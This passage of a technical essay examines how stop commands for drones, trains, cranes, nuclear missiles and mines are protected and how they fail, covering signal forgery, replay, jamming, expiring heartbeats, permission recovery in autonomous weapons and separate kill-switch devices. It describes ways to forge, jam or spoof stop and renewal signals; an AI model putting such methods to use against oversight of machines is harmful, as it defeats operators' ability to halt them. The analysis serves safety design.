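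The record is also skewed in the other direction, because a fallback that brings a drone safely home rarely makes the news. Lost links are routine and seldom have serious consequences, as The Register pointed out after the Fire Scout incident. To work out how often a lost link prevents someone from stopping a drone, researchers would need to know how many armed flights lost contact, what each drone did next and whether anyone was trying to stop it. No military has published those figures for its drones in combat.

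## Protecting the stop command from forgery

In August 1980, a Polish freight train set off without permission near Otłoczyn, toward an oncoming passenger train. The dispatchers knew the trains were about to collide but could not stop either one, and 67 people died. Poland's railways then decided to introduce Radio-Stop, a radio signal that makes trains brake automatically, according to *Radio-Stop nie wiadomo skąd* (2023), an article in the Polish rail magazine *Z Biegiem Szyn*.

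The signal contains no proof of who sent it. On the night of 25 August 2023, someone sent it repeatedly around Szczecin, delaying more than 20 services, while the Russian national anthem played over railway radios. More false stops followed elsewhere, and Radio Poland's *False emergency signals stop trains across Poland* (2023) reported that nearly 100 trains were stopped or delayed that weekend. On the Sunday, police arrested two men in Białystok, one of them a police officer, according to Notes from Poland's *Policeman among those arrested over disruption of Poland's train system* (2023). After the arrests, the rail operator, PKP PLK, recorded false signals in four regions by 1 p.m. on one day (*Poland investigates further cases of railway disruptions*).

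Some politicians suspected Russia, while a Polish cybersecurity website said pranksters were more likely. The rail regulator had already counted between 482 and 709 false stops a year from 2018 to 2022, and said that thieves had sent some of them to halt freight trains and steal gravel, crushed stone or fuel.

Radio-Stop was still useful. Poland's state auditors credited it with preventing 58 accidents between the start of 2012 and mid-2017, when PKP PLK recorded 1,873 unauthorised signals, or about 32 false stops for each accident prevented. If a security check had blocked every false signal but also one genuine signal in 20, it would have avoided 1,873 delays but allowed about three of the 58 accidents to happen.

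Ireneusz Merchel, the head of PKP PLK, says in Radio Kraków's *Wymiana urządzeń Radio Stop zajmie polskim liniom kolejowym jeszcze rok* that the dispatcher and driver contact each other immediately after a suspicious signal, and the trains move again within minutes. Because each delay was so short, a check that unreliable would have done more harm than good unless the accidents were very minor.

### What each check costs

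Adding a check to a stop command usually makes false stops less likely and missed stops more likely, though not by equal amounts.

| Added check | False stops it prevents | Missed stops it can cause |
|---|---|---|
| A code made with a secret key | Commands from anyone without the key | The operator has lost the key, or the machine's copy is corrupt |
| A timestamp or counter | Recordings of old commands | A clock is wrong, or the command arrives late |
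| A limit on attempts | Guesses | Wrong codes use up the attempts before the right one arrives |
| A second key-holder | Commands from one thief or disloyal insider | One of the two is absent or out of contact |

Jamming resilience makes forging a stop command more attractive to an enemy, which gives designers more reason to add checks against it. If a drone lands whenever it loses its link, an enemy can stop it by jamming and has little need to forge a command. If the drone instead carries on without a link, jamming no longer ends its mission, but a forged stop command still would, and only one short message has to get through.

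### How a drone checks a command

Many small drones exchange messages with their ground stations using a protocol called MAVLink. Its optional security feature, described in MAVLink's *Message Signing (Authentication)*, works as follows for a stop command:

1. Before the flight, the owner loads the same secret key, a 32-byte number, into the drone and the ground station, preferably over a cable.
2. When the operator orders a stop, the ground station adds the time and a number identifying the radio link to the message.
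3. It feeds the key and all of this into SHA-256, a standard function that turns any input into a scrambled number of fixed length. Nobody can feasibly work backwards from the result to the key. The ground station attaches the first 48 bits as a signature.
4. The drone repeats the calculation with its own copy of the key. If the results differ, either the sender had the wrong key or the message changed on the way, and the drone discards it.
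5. The drone checks the time. It discards a message that is older than the last one it accepted from the same sender on that link, or more than a minute behind its own clock. This prevents a replay attack, in which an enemy records a genuine command and transmits it again later.
6. If the message passes both checks, the drone accepts it.

In symbols, with $\Vert$ meaning "followed by",

$$\text{signature} = \text{first 48 bits of SHA-256}(\text{key} \,\Vert\, \text{message} \,\Vert\, \text{link} \,\Vert\, \text{time})$$

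There are $2^{48}$ possible signatures, about 281 trillion, so an enemy who tried 1,000 a second would need almost 9,000 years to try them all. The signature, time and link number add 13 bytes to each message. This adds little delay on an ordinary link, but it would delay the command by about two seconds on the 50 bit/s stop channel described earlier.

### How a genuine stop can fail

The operator may not have the key needed to sign a stop command. PX4's *MAVLink Message Signing*, part of the manual for a widely used open-source autopilot, warns that software alone can't recover a drone whose key is lost. The developers chose this because an attacker could use any recovery method that worked by radio. The owner has to remove the drone's memory card or plug into its circuit board, which is impossible in flight. PX4 also blocks key changes while the drone is armed (its motors are ready to run).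 If the only ground station with the key breaks down during a flight, a spare without it can't stop the drone.

PX4 accepts a few kinds of safety message without a signature, including collision warnings and the positions of nearby aircraft, because they may come from equipment that can't sign them. Stop commands are not among these exceptions.

A wrong clock can also block a stop. MAVLink reduces this risk by having each side move its clock forward whenever it receives a correctly signed message with a later time, but this can also spread an error. Suppose a ground station's clock is ten minutes fast, and the drone moves its own clock ahead to match. The station then fails, and a spare with the right key and the right time sends a stop command. The drone discards the command because its timestamp is ten minutes behind the drone's clock. Normally the spare would have moved its clock forward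 to match after receiving a message from the drone, but it can't if a jammer is blocking the downlink. Jamming the downlink could therefore cause a missed stop even when the command path is clear.

The drone will also reject a stop command as out of date if a newer routine message on the same link arrives first. In *Dropping signed packets on transports that don't guarantee packet order*, a discussion among drone developers, one developer advises resending any message that has to get through. The ground station must sign each copy with a new timestamp, or the drone will reject it too.

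Damage to the drone can cause either kind of error. PX4 reads its key from the memory card when it starts up. If the key is corrupted, the drone rejects every command its owner signs. If the key file is missing, PX4 turns signing off and accepts commands from anyone. MAVLink's documentation suggests that a ground station could still display the position of a drone with a corrupted key, marked as untrusted, to help its owner find it, but the owner would still be unable to stop it.

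### One key-holder or several

A stop command also needs a person to send it, and that person may be asleep, dead or out of contact. Giving keys to more people reduces this risk but gives an enemy more keys to steal. The table compares four rules, assuming that each key-holder has a 95% chance of being able to send a stop when needed, that an enemy has a 1% chance of getting any given key, and that these events are independent.

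| Who can stop the machine | Chance of a missed stop | Chance that an enemy can forge a stop |
|---|---|---|
| One key-holder | 5% | 1% |
| Any one of three | 0.01% | 3% |
| All three together | 14% | 0.0001% |
| Any two of three | 0.7% | 0.03% |

A stop command that requires any two of three people is harder to forge than one that requires a single person, and it still works if one of the three can't be reached. But this advantage depends on the three being independent of each other. If they all work in the same command post, one power cut could prevent all of them from sending the command.

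Heavy jamming can make the two-of-three rule less reliable than a single key-holder. If each key-holder sends a separate message and each message gets through with probability $p$, at least two of the three arrive with probability $3p^2 - 2p^3$, which is higher than $p$ only when $p$ is above one half. When $p$ is 30%, a single key-holder would succeed 30% of the time and the two-of-three rule only 22%. The key-holders could avoid this by combining their approvals on the ground and sending a single message, but they would first have to reach each other.

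Requiring a second person to approve the stop command also takes time. In the earlier example of a drone that attacked a wrong target every 30 seconds, a 30-second wait for the second approval would allow one more wrong attack.

None of these rules helps if the false stop comes from inside the machine. In *Crisis Management System on Rail Networks in Poland* (Zubrzycka-Wasil), an official of Poland's Supreme Audit Office recounts a dispute over trains that would not run after a rival of their manufacturer serviced them. The rival hired hackers, who found signs that the manufacturer might have programmed the trains to fail, for example after more than ten days at a competitor's workshop. The audit office hasn't investigated, so this remains a suspicion. If it is correct, no check on radio messages could have prevented these false stops.

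### Adding authentication to old railways

American freight trains have a weakness similar to Radio-Stop's. According to SecurityWeek, a device on the last wagon reports to the locomotive by radio and can apply the brakes at the rear on command. In July 2025 the US cybersecurity agency CISA disclosed that the link had no adequate way to verify who sent a command. The link relies on a checksum, a number used to detect accidental errors in a message. Computing a checksum requires no secret, so a forger can produce a valid one.

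CISA's *End-of-Train and Head-of-Train Remote Linking Protocol* (2025) warns that an attacker could send forged commands that stop a train suddenly or make its brakes fail. Brake failure is worse because it could prevent a genuine stop. CISA had received no reports of anyone exploiting the weakness, and an attacker couldn't do so over the internet.

According to Particle.news' *CISA Issues CVE for Freight Train Braking Flaw*, the researcher Neil Smith first reported the weakness in 2012, and the Association of American Railroads intends to introduce a replacement protocol, IEEE 802.16t, by 2027. Siemens, which makes some of the devices, attributes the problem to the shared protocol and plans no software fix.

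Replacing a shared protocol is slow partly because both ends of the link have to change. If a new device rejects unsigned commands, an old locomotive can't apply the rear brakes through it. But if the device accepts them until every locomotive has new equipment, a forger can keep using the old format. During the changeover, railways can risk missed stops, risk false stops, or keep each train's equipment matched, which is harder when wagons and locomotives move between companies.

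Poland has the same difficulty. Its infrastructure ministry told parliament in January 2025 that PKP PLK had begun replacing 500 old radio sets with ones that could handle a harder-to-imitate stop signal (Ministerstwo Infrastruktury, 2025). The company planned to start analysing such a signal that year, and train companies would have to approve it. Replacing the radios would cost about 200 million złoty in all, and the train companies would pay much of it, according to Radio Kraków's *PKP PLK*.

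Poland can't switch off Radio-Stop completely until a digital system called GSM-R is running. By January 2025, GSM-R equipment covered about 1,600 km of line. A project for about 13,800 km was under way, but the ministry couldn't give a completion date. Monitored use of the GSM-R voice service began on a line from Warsaw in September 2025, according to gov.pl.

### Destroying a nuclear missile after launch

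Missed stops and false stops both do the most harm with nuclear missiles. A missile launched by mistake could destroy a city and start a war if nobody can stop it. An enemy who can forge the stop command could destroy a country's missiles in flight and leave that country unable to retaliate.

In a 1971 agreement, the United States and the Soviet Union each undertook to make every effort to disarm or destroy any nuclear weapon of its own involved in an accidental or unauthorised launch. Nearly two decades later the United States still had no way to do this remotely, although its test missiles carried destruct devices. Frankel (1990), in *Aborting Unauthorized Launches of Nuclear-armed Ballistic Missiles through Postlaunch Destruction*, proposed adding one to operational missiles. Frankel, a physicist at the University of Pennsylvania, had searched for an official study of the idea and found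 none. For a long-range missile the procedure would be:

1. Sensors near the silo or on satellites detect the launch.
2. A control centre receives the report, and people with the authority to order a launch decide whether this one was authorised.
3. If it wasn't, the centre sends a destruct code through a satellite to the warhead while it is in space.
4. A conventional explosion, or a deliberately weak nuclear one, destroys the warhead.
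5. The government tells the target country exactly when and where to look, so that it can confirm the destruction.

Only disarming the warhead would be cheaper, but the target country would still see it coming on radar and might retaliate before it landed. The abort therefore has to stop the attack and also convince a frightened adversary that the attack has been stopped.

The radio link would be fairly easy to build. Frankel calculates that a 12-watt transmitter on a high-orbit satellite would be enough, even if it broadcast 50 codes six times each within ten minutes. This calculation accounts for receiver noise but not for jamming.

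Each missile would hold a secret random 32-bit number, and anyone sending a stop command would have to supply the same number. There are about 4.3 billion possibilities, so if the receiver allowed 100 attempts, an enemy guessing at random would have about a 1 in 43 million chance of success. Against 1,000 missiles with different codes, the chance of destroying even one would be about 1 in 43,000. However, someone who wanted an unauthorised missile to arrive could exploit the limit by sending it 100 wrong codes, after which it might ignore the right one.

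Theft is a more serious threat than guessing. General Thomas Power, who led the US Strategic Air Command, objected that a recall or self-destruct mechanism would let people with inside knowledge turn the weapon into a dud. Strategic Air Command refused to put destruct devices on operational missiles because it feared the Soviets might find a way to trigger all the devices in flight (Amida's *Disabling a Nuclear Weapon in Midflight*, which quotes the writer Eric Schlosser).

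Frankel proposes changing the codes regularly and storing them in several places, so that a spy in one place could steal only some of them. Control centres could also hold separate parts of each code, with any $n$ of the $m$ parts enough to reconstruct it. But Frankel concedes that no arrangement can eliminate the risk of espionage, and quotes the former national security adviser McGeorge Bundy as saying that a president would want to hear that there was no risk.

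Frankel proposes a second secret, the "disable code". The destruct receiver would stay on in peacetime and during a crisis. Once the president had irrevocably decided to attack, the control centre would send the disable code to turn the receiver off permanently, so that an enemy with stolen destruct codes could no longer use them.

This deals with Power's objection when a country attacks deliberately, provided that the disable code arrives. It works less well for launch on warning, in which a country fires because its sensors report incoming missiles. Frankel wouldn't send the disable code at launch in that case, because waiting would give the country about 20 more minutes to find out whether the warning was false. But if the warning was true, the missiles would be flying with their receivers on, and an enemy with stolen codes could destroy them. A president would have to choose between being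 able to undo a mistaken launch and protecting the missiles from stolen codes.

The disable code also needs protection, since a rogue crew that obtained it could make its own missile impossible to stop. Frankel suggests keeping the code with senior commanders, even if they have delegated launch authority to lower ranks. Frankel's conclusion that there is no scientific, cryptographic or logical reason to reject the system on national security grounds is too strong for launch on warning. But fear that the code could be stolen is a weak reason to leave a government unable to stop a missile it never ordered launched.

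### Weaker checks for stopping than for attacking

For most machines, a false stop does much less harm than a missed one. This is a reason to accept a stop command on weaker evidence than an order to attack. Let $g$ be the chance that a doubtful command is genuine, $F$ the harm from a false stop and $M$ the harm from a missed stop. Obeying the command is better when

$$g > \frac{F}{F+M}$$

If obeying a forged stop command does $F = 1$ unit of harm and ignoring a genuine one does $M = 200$, a drone should obey a stop command that has only a 0.5% chance of being genuine. But if a wrong attack does 200 units of harm and ignoring a genuine attack order does 1, the drone should be at least 99.5% sure the order is genuine before it attacks. A designer could therefore let any one of three key-holders halt a drone but require two of them to approve an attack.

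The checks can also come after the stop. Polish trains brake first, and the dispatcher and driver talk before the train moves again. A drone could hold fire immediately on a weakly verified command and require a fully verified one before resuming. A forger could then delay the mission but couldn't make the drone attack anything.

This arrangement is much less attractive in war, because an enemy can keep sending false stops. Polish accident investigators recorded 706 uses of Radio-Stop in 2021, 460 of them by unidentified people. Even if all 460 were false, about a third of the signals came from railway staff, so obeying every signal was still sensible. If an enemy sent a drone 1,000 forged commands for every real one, $g$ would fall to about 0.1%, below the threshold in the example. $F$ would also rise, because a drone that kept stopping would never finish its mission.

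A weak check is also dangerous if one command can stop many machines. The robotaxis that stalled in San Francisco blocked fire engines and an ambulance, and a forger who could halt a whole fleet could do the same deliberately. Designers can limit this harm by letting a weakly verified command stop only one machine.

The safeguards on a stop command should also depend on what the machine does when it stops. Holding fire is usually harmless, but a drone that shuts off its motors may fall on someone. A drone could accept an order to hold fire from any one key-holder but require two key-holders for an order to shut off its motors.

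Holding fire could be fatal for a convoy that relies on a gun to protect it from missiles, so a remote stop command needs strong checks. Soldiers travelling with the gun could also have a switch on the mounting that cuts its power. The switch would not need a code, because an enemy would have to reach the vehicle to use it.

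## Permission that expires unless it is renewed

A jammer can block a stop command even if the operator has signed it. Designers can get around this with an expiring permission, which is authority to act that lapses after a set time or distance, or under a set condition, unless someone renews it. The operator stops the machine by not renewing the permission. No message has to get through, so a jammer that cuts the link also stops the machine.

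In the earlier example, a faulty drone attacked a wrong target every 30 seconds and used all ten munitions if jamming blocked the stop command. Suppose its permission now lapses after six seconds without a signal, and it needs eight more seconds to break off. If the jamming and the fault start together, the drone halts after 14 seconds and one wrong attack, before anyone has noticed the problem. If the link is clear and the operator takes a minute to notice and decide, the drone makes three wrong attacks, the same as with an ordinary stop command.

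The disadvantage is that anyone with a jammer can now halt the drone. Unlike a forged stop command, which causes a false stop, a forged renewal keeps a machine running while its owner is trying to stop it. Renewals therefore need strict checks, even on a machine that accepts an order to hold fire with only weak evidence that the order is genuine. If a strict check rejects a genuine renewal, the machine only stops unnecessarily.

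### How many missed heartbeats to allow

The most common form of expiring permission uses a heartbeat, a regular signal whose absence means the machine has lost contact. The machine only has to measure the time since the last valid signal. Its designers have to choose how many signals in a row it may miss before it halts.

Let $p$ be the chance of losing any one signal, and suppose that each loss is independent of the others. If the machine halts after $k$ misses in a row, a false stop happens when one signal arrives and the next $k$ don't. With one signal a second, the expected number of false stops per hour is about

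$$3600\,(1-p)\,p^k$$

With a 10% loss rate, halting after three misses gives about 3.2 false stops an hour, while halting after six gives about one in 309 hours. Waiting for six misses also delays intended stops by three more seconds, during which a drone flying at 100 km/h travels another 83 m. Even with the six-miss rule, if 100 drones were in the air, one would stop by mistake about every three hours.

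Sending heartbeats more often lets a drone stop sooner and makes mistaken stops rarer. At ten heartbeats a second, a drone could halt after nine misses, which takes less than a second, and stop by mistake only once in about 31,000 hours. But the slow, jam-resistant stop channel described earlier needs four seconds to send 200 bits. If each heartbeat were 200 bits, three misses would take 12 seconds. A regular heartbeat also gives an enemy a steady signal to trace.

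### Losses that come in bursts

The calculation fails if losses cluster, as they do when a drone flies behind a hill or an enemy jams in bursts. In every row of this table, the drone loses 10% of its heartbeats on average. The figures assume it resumes when the signal returns.

| Pattern of losses | False stops, halting after 3 misses | False stops, halting after 6 misses |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 3.2 an hour | 1 in 309 hours |
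| Clustered: after one loss, an 80% chance of another | 46 an hour | 24 an hour |
| A jammer transmits for six seconds in every minute | 60 an hour | 60 an hour |

When losses are independent, each extra miss the designers allow makes false stops ten times rarer. Allowing more misses helps against a burst only if the limit is longer than the burst. If the designers raised the limit to seven, the jammer could still force a stop by transmitting for seven seconds. Designers who estimate the rate of false stops from the average loss rate can therefore be wrong by a factor of thousands, and would do better to record how long the gaps last on real flights.

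A long timeout lets a system keep operating through most bursts of jamming, but it also delays the stop. During a 60-second timeout like the DeltaQuad's, a drone flying at 100 km/h would cover 1.7 km.

### Who sends the heartbeat

A heartbeat may show only that a computer on the ground is working. If the ground station sends it automatically, the signal continues even if the operator is asleep or looking at a frozen screen. Hoist Magazine describes a crane remote that avoids this with a button the operator must hold down to keep the crane's main power switch closed. If the operator drops the remote, the power goes off.

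Renewing permission is harder with many machines. An operator renewing permission for ten drones once a minute would have to make a decision every six seconds, and would probably start pressing the button without looking. One compromise is to monitor the link with an automatic heartbeat signal every second, and to require a person to renew only the permission to attack, every few minutes.

### Limits the machine checks by itself

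Other expiring permissions need no contact after launch. They rely on something the machine measures, which an enemy may be able to corrupt.

| Limit | What the machine measures | How an enemy could corrupt it |
|---|---|---|
| Heartbeat | Time since the last valid signal | Forge or replay signals to keep the machine running |
| Time | Time since launch or the last renewal | Fake the satellite time, if the machine sets its clock by it |
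| Area | Its own position | Fake a position inside the permitted area |
| Ammunition | Shots fired | Use decoys to draw the permitted shots |
| Self-neutralising fuse | Time since arming, or nothing if a battery simply runs down | No signal to fake, though someone could tamper with it |

A time limit shortens the period in which a machine that is out of contact can do harm, and so weakens the case for stopping it early under the stopping rule described earlier. If a Harpy's permission to attack lapsed after 40 minutes, it could not break a ceasefire that began an hour after launch. The clock is easy to protect, because a simple onboard timer drifts by only a few seconds a day and needs no radio signal to correct it. A drone that sets its clock by satellite is more vulnerable, because a false signal could set the clock back and extend its permission.

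Area limits are the easiest to spoof. A drone given a false satellite position could cross a border while its software still places it well inside the permitted area. False positions may have sent Ukrainian drones into Estonia. Spoofing can also cause false stops. DroneXL's *GPS-Denied Drone Flight* (2026) explains that the PX4 autopilot can check its boundary against either the raw satellite position or the flight computer's best estimate, and that a corrupted position can trigger the boundary response when the drone hasn't crossed the boundary.

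An enemy can also end a drone's permission by jamming satellite navigation. ArduPilot, another open-source autopilot, can continue briefly on motion sensors alone, but DroneXL gives 10 to 30 seconds as the realistic limit. After that, a drone without another way to navigate would have to treat its unknown position as outside the permitted area. A drone with camera-based navigation can keep going, but it must allow for error in its estimated position. If that error could reach 500 m, the drone should turn back at least 500 m before the boundary.

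Ammunition limits are cruder but more reliable. A drone that carries two munitions can't make more than two wrong attacks, whatever happens to its radio or software. A software limit on a drone carrying ten is more flexible, because an operator can release more shots later. But it depends on the software that counts the shots.

Several limits together are harder to defeat than one. A drone that flies at 100 km/h and has a 20-minute limit can travel only about 33 km in still air, even if a spoofer has completely corrupted its position estimate.

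### Cranes that stop when the signal disappears

Industry has long used expiring permission to protect workers. According to Hoist Magazine, the EU's Machinery Directive requires a wirelessly controlled machine to stop automatically when it doesn't receive correct signals, including after a loss of communication. IEC's *Safety of machinery* (2017), an international standard for wireless machine controls, calls this a passive stop. An active stop requires the remote to send a stop signal.

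Interference, excessive range or a flat battery can cause a passive stop, and the operator can also cause one on purpose. IEC requires a quick way to end transmission, and accepts a battery that the operator can remove without tools as one.

When the operator isn't giving a command, the remote can send "neutral frames", which maintain contact without starting anything dangerous. The receiver accepts a message as valid only if it has the right address and passes an error check. One way to meet the standard is to keep the chance of an undetected corrupt message below 1 in 100 million when interference flips one bit in every 1,000. At ten messages a second, that would allow about one undetected corrupt message every 2,800 hours. For safety functions, IEC sets a separate limit on undetected errors per hour.

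The rules allow the acceptable gap between signals to vary by machine. DGUV Test's *Principles of testing and certification of wireless control equipment* (2020), which German testers use alongside the IEC standard, requires manufacturers to set the longest tolerable gap through a risk assessment. The machine must stop automatically if the gap exceeds that limit, and testers measure how long it takes. A crane must also respond to a shutdown command within 550 milliseconds. To stop that quickly through missed heartbeats alone, it would need to receive several heartbeats a second.

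When the signal returns, IEC requires a deliberate action, such as releasing a button and pressing it again, before the machine can resume. The receiver must also wait for a neutral frame before it acts on any dangerous command, so a button that was already pressed or stuck when contact returned can't restart the machine.

These rules suit cranes because most interference is accidental and a stationary crane is usually safe. They are also beginning to address deliberate attacks. IEC's *Safety of machinery* (2025), a draft second edition on which voting closed in February 2026, adds levels of protection against jamming and against recording and replaying signals. Replay is the more serious threat to a passive stop, because a recorded heartbeat could keep a machine running after its operator stops transmitting.

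Also, only the person holding the remote can withhold permission. Hoist Magazine notes that a 1998 European standard for lifting machines prohibited manufacturers from labelling the remote's stop button as an emergency stop, because a bystander might not be able to find the remote. A crane therefore also needs a stop button in a fixed, visible place.

### Mines that stop working

A mine may have no communication link, so its permission has to expire without anyone's help. The United Nations' *Amended Protocol II* (1996), a treaty on mines and booby traps, sets figures for this. They apply to anti-personnel mines that artillery, rockets or aircraft deliver:

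- No more than 10% of activated mines may fail to destroy themselves within 30 days.
- Each mine must also have a backup that deactivates it by exhausting an essential component, such as a battery. With both mechanisms, no more than one in 1,000 may still work as a mine after 120 days.

Out of 10,000 mines, up to 1,000 could therefore fail to destroy themselves in the first month, and up to ten could still work after four months. If the two mechanisms failed independently, the backup would have to disable at least 99% of the mines that hadn't exploded. A battery can do better than an independent backup, because if it runs flat too early, the self-destruct timer may fail but the mine also stops working.

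Some mines have an anti-handling device, which sets them off when someone tampers with them. The treaty also prohibits self-deactivating mines whose anti-handling device can keep working after the mine itself has deactivated. Designers of armed drones could apply the same principle. If a drone's permission to attack expires but its permission to defend itself doesn't, it may still fire on whoever comes to recover it.

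The limits are strict only for some mines. Hand-laid anti-personnel mines must meet the same figures unless soldiers monitor them inside a marked and fenced area, with a few exceptions. For other remotely delivered mines, such as anti-vehicle mines, the treaty requires a self-destruct or self-neutralising mechanism only "to the extent feasible" and sets no failure rates. The treaty took effect in December 1998 and has 107 parties, according to the United Nations' *Protocol II, as amended on 3 May 1996* (1996).

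The figures are design requirements, so they don't show how many mines stop working in practice. A mine that meets them can still injure someone who steps on it in the first month. Expiry limits how long a weapon is dangerous, but if the fighting ends sooner, no one can use radio to disarm a mine that has no receiver.

### Getting permission back

A crane restarts when its operator deliberately restarts it, but a weapon that has lost contact may have to determine by itself whether conditions have improved enough to attack again. Burak Oktenli, an independent researcher, proposed a rule for such weapons in an August 2026 article for the Modern War Institute. Under his rule, the weapon immediately loses permission to attack when the evidence supporting that permission degrades. It regains permission only after good evidence has lasted for some time, other sources have confirmed the evidence,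 an operator has given new approval, or some combination of these.

Oktenli gives the example of a munition circling inside an area that a commander has approved. It loses its link, its satellite navigation becomes unreliable, and smoke or decoys confuse its sensors. The software correctly withdraws the munition's permission to attack. Then one clean position update arrives, or the link returns for a moment. If the software restores permission as readily as it withdrew it, that brief improvement could be enough for the munition to attack.

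The weapon can then switch repeatedly between being allowed to attack and not, which Oktenli calls "permission flapping". Suppose software scores the quality of its evidence from 0 to 1 and permits an attack whenever the score is at least 0.6. Successive scores of 0.62, 0.58, 0.63, 0.57 and 0.64 would change the permission four times. An enemy could produce this pattern with short pulses of jamming, and so influence when the weapon may fire.

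Engineers prevent such switching with hysteresis, which uses different thresholds for switching off and on. Oktenli's *Authority-Governed Assured Autonomy Rover Testbed* describes a design for a small test rover that reduces the rover's authority when the score falls below 0.6 and increases it only above 0.8. With the same five scores, permission would change once, at 0.58. The rover must also spend a minimum time at each level before it moves up. *Agentic Architecture of Information Systems. The AAM/5C Model* (2026) gives the underlying result from control theory. Switching too quickly between stable settings can make a system unstable, and spending long enough in each on average prevents this.

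The rover's design also allows no more than two changes of level in ten seconds. This limit would conflict with Oktenli's own rule if it applied to every change. The rover has four levels, so falling from full autonomy to safe mode one level at a time takes three changes, and the limit would delay the third. The limit should apply only to increases in authority.

Oktenli's proposal has four parts:

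1. **Define the evidence for each action.** Navigating, transmitting, tracking a target and attacking it each need their own list of conditions, such as working sensors, a reliable position and a confirmed target identity. Legal and operational reviewers see the lists before anyone uses the weapon.
2. **Treat losing and regaining permission differently.** A failed mandatory condition takes effect at once. Recovery takes longer, so that one clean image doesn't cancel 30 seconds of corrupted ones.
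3. **Tie permission to the evidence that earned it.** If the target track, the position estimate or the software version changes before the attack, the earlier authorisation no longer counts.
4. **Attack the recovery process in tests.** Testers should record what the weapon is allowed to do throughout a jamming attack, and check whether pulses make it switch back and forth or recover too early.

*From Emergence to Reversibility* (2026), which studies groups of cooperating software agents, supports the third part. When a supervisor lifts a restriction, the group can reuse what it has learned about routes but should reject approvals from before the restriction. The paper also shows how resilience can undo a stop. If a supervisor cuts a relay to prevent agents from dispatching goods, a repair program may detect only a broken link and build another one. Similarly, a drone network that automatically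 finds new radio paths could keep delivering renewals after its owner had switched off a relay to stop them.

Oktenli doesn't propose one recovery time for every weapon. A short-range defensive system facing many missiles needs a different rule from a munition circling near civilians. If missiles take 20 seconds to arrive, a gun that must wait 30 seconds to regain permission would miss the whole attack.

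### Would jammers gain a sanctuary?

Oktenli considers the objection that an enemy who knew the rule would jam continuously and create a sanctuary where weapons could not attack. Oktenli replies that leaving a weapon's permissions unchanged doesn't defeat the jamming, and "simply converts uncertainty into permission". A weapon should also lose only the permissions whose supporting evidence has failed. It might lose permission to attack but still be allowed to navigate, observe, follow a target or return to a chosen area. It could keep permission to attack some kinds of target if several independent onboard sensors agreed.

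This makes the sanctuary less useful without removing it. A reusable drone that can't attack can still bring back the position of an enemy gun for artillery to use. Permission to observe is little use for a one-way munition with ten minutes of battery left, especially if jamming also prevents it from reporting what it sees. Oktenli adds that the enemy is already jamming, but it would probably jam more if jamming reliably stopped attacks.

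Slow recovery can also make a sanctuary easier to maintain. Suppose a weapon needs 30 seconds of clean evidence to regain permission. An enemy who jams for one second in every 30 can keep it from ever attacking. If permission returned as soon as the signal did, the same pulses would stop the weapon from attacking only about a thirtieth of the time. Oktenli argues against restoring permission too quickly because intermittent jamming takes fewer resources than continuous jamming and is harder to locate. The same facts are a reason not to restore it too slowly, because a rule that stops the enemy from triggering attacks also makes it easier for the enemy to prevent them.

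Fresh approval from an operator could solve much of this problem. The 29 seconds between pulses leave plenty of time for a signed renewal, which the weapon could accept instead of waiting. This doesn't help if the weapon has no contact with its operator and the pulses are disrupting its navigation or sensors. Its designers then have to choose between a longer recovery time, which protects people near the target, and a shorter one, which preserves more of the weapon's military value.

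### Evidence for the proposal

No field results for Oktenli's rule appear to be public. The nearest evidence comes from simulations of related software. Oktenli reports in *Quantifying the Sim-to-Real Governance Gap* that 3.4% of this software's actions were unsafe in 350 runs across seven fault scenarios. The figure was 42.3% for software with a single threshold and 18.7% for Simplex, an older method that switches to a simpler backup controller.

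For the proposed physical tests, Oktenli defines an unsafe action as a command that exceeds the speed or turning limit for the rover's current level of authority. If the simulations used the same definition, they mainly show that the software kept the rover within its own limits. They don't show how often a weapon would regain permission while its sensors were pointed at the wrong target. *Authority-Governed UAV Autonomy for Contested Environments* (Oktenli, 2026) reports another 250 simulated drone runs, including cases of GPS spoofing and radio loss, but these didn't measure delays on physical hardware either.

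Oktenli has proposed 75 runs with the physical rover, some with blocked sensors and disrupted communications. These would test whether the scoring works with real sensor noise. Testing the recovery rule itself would also require an opponent who knows the recovery time and adjusts the jamming to it.

Oktenli's report on the recovery software, *Cognitive Authority Recovery Architecture (CARA)* (2026), lists two gaps that matter for controllability. There is no formal proof that nothing can bypass the software, and the software doesn't cryptographically sign its decisions. Without signatures, an attacker who got into the weapon's computer might be able to forge a decision to restore permission.

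Any permission that software enforces can also fail to expire if that software is faulty. In an earlier article for the Modern War Institute (June 2026), Oktenli therefore recommends putting the check outside the AI system, at the point where the system acts. Before a high-stakes action, the system would wait a limited time for authorisation and abort if none arrived.

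## A separate device that ends the mission

Oktenli wants the check outside the AI system because a faulty computer shouldn't be able to block its own shutdown. A stop command sent to a drone's flight computer works only if that computer can still read the command, run the right routine and control the motors. The fault that made the stop necessary may have disabled any of these functions, just as a fault disabled the command equipment on Intelsat's runaway satellite.

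A flight termination system is a device, separate from the main flight computer, that ends an unsafe flight. US military test ranges and NASA share a standard for these devices, the Range Commanders Council's *Flight Termination Systems Commonality Standard* (2025). It requires the device to keep working when any other system on the vehicle fails. In practice the device needs its own version of four things:

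- a receiver, so that the stop command doesn't pass through a radio or computer that may have failed
- a power source, so that one electrical fault can't disable both the vehicle and the device
- sensors, if the device decides for itself when to act, so that a wrong position in the flight computer doesn't also mislead the device
- an actuator, meaning a way to end the flight that the flight computer can't block, such as a relay that cuts its power or an explosive that splits a fuel tank

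For drones with an autopilot, the standard also allows the ordinary control link to serve as a second way to end the flight, but the independent device has priority and the ordinary link must not be able to override it.

### A kill switch for test drones

The US Army Research Laboratory built a simple device of this kind for tests flying several drones at once. Marshall and Everson (2019), in *Design and Implementation of a Wireless Kill-Switch System for Multi-Agent Unmanned*, explain that the laboratory normally assigned each drone its own operator and safety observer. This arrangement becomes impractical with many drones, and an operator may not be able to tell which one is failing.

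The ground station is a box with a switch for each of eight drones and another that stops all of them. Each drone carries an air unit with its own battery, radio and small processor. A stop works like this:

1. The operator flips a switch, and the ground station broadcasts a one-byte command every 0.15 seconds for as long as the switch is on.
2. The air unit receives the command and opens a relay on the wire that powers the flight controller.
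3. The flight controller shuts down and the drone falls.
4. The air unit sends a confirmation, which turns on a light at the ground station.

If the operator can't identify the failing drone, the only remaining choice is to drop all eight. A "revive" switch restores power, but the flight controller restarts with its motors disarmed, so a falling drone can't recover.

The relay stays closed unless a stop command arrives, so the drone flies on if the air unit loses its signal or its battery runs flat. This keeps the kill switch from causing false stops, but anyone who jams its 915 MHz link can cause a missed stop. After about two seconds without a reply, a light goes out to warn the operator that the kill switch has lost contact with that drone. The command byte contains nothing to prove who sent it, which is less of a problem on a guarded test range than in combat.

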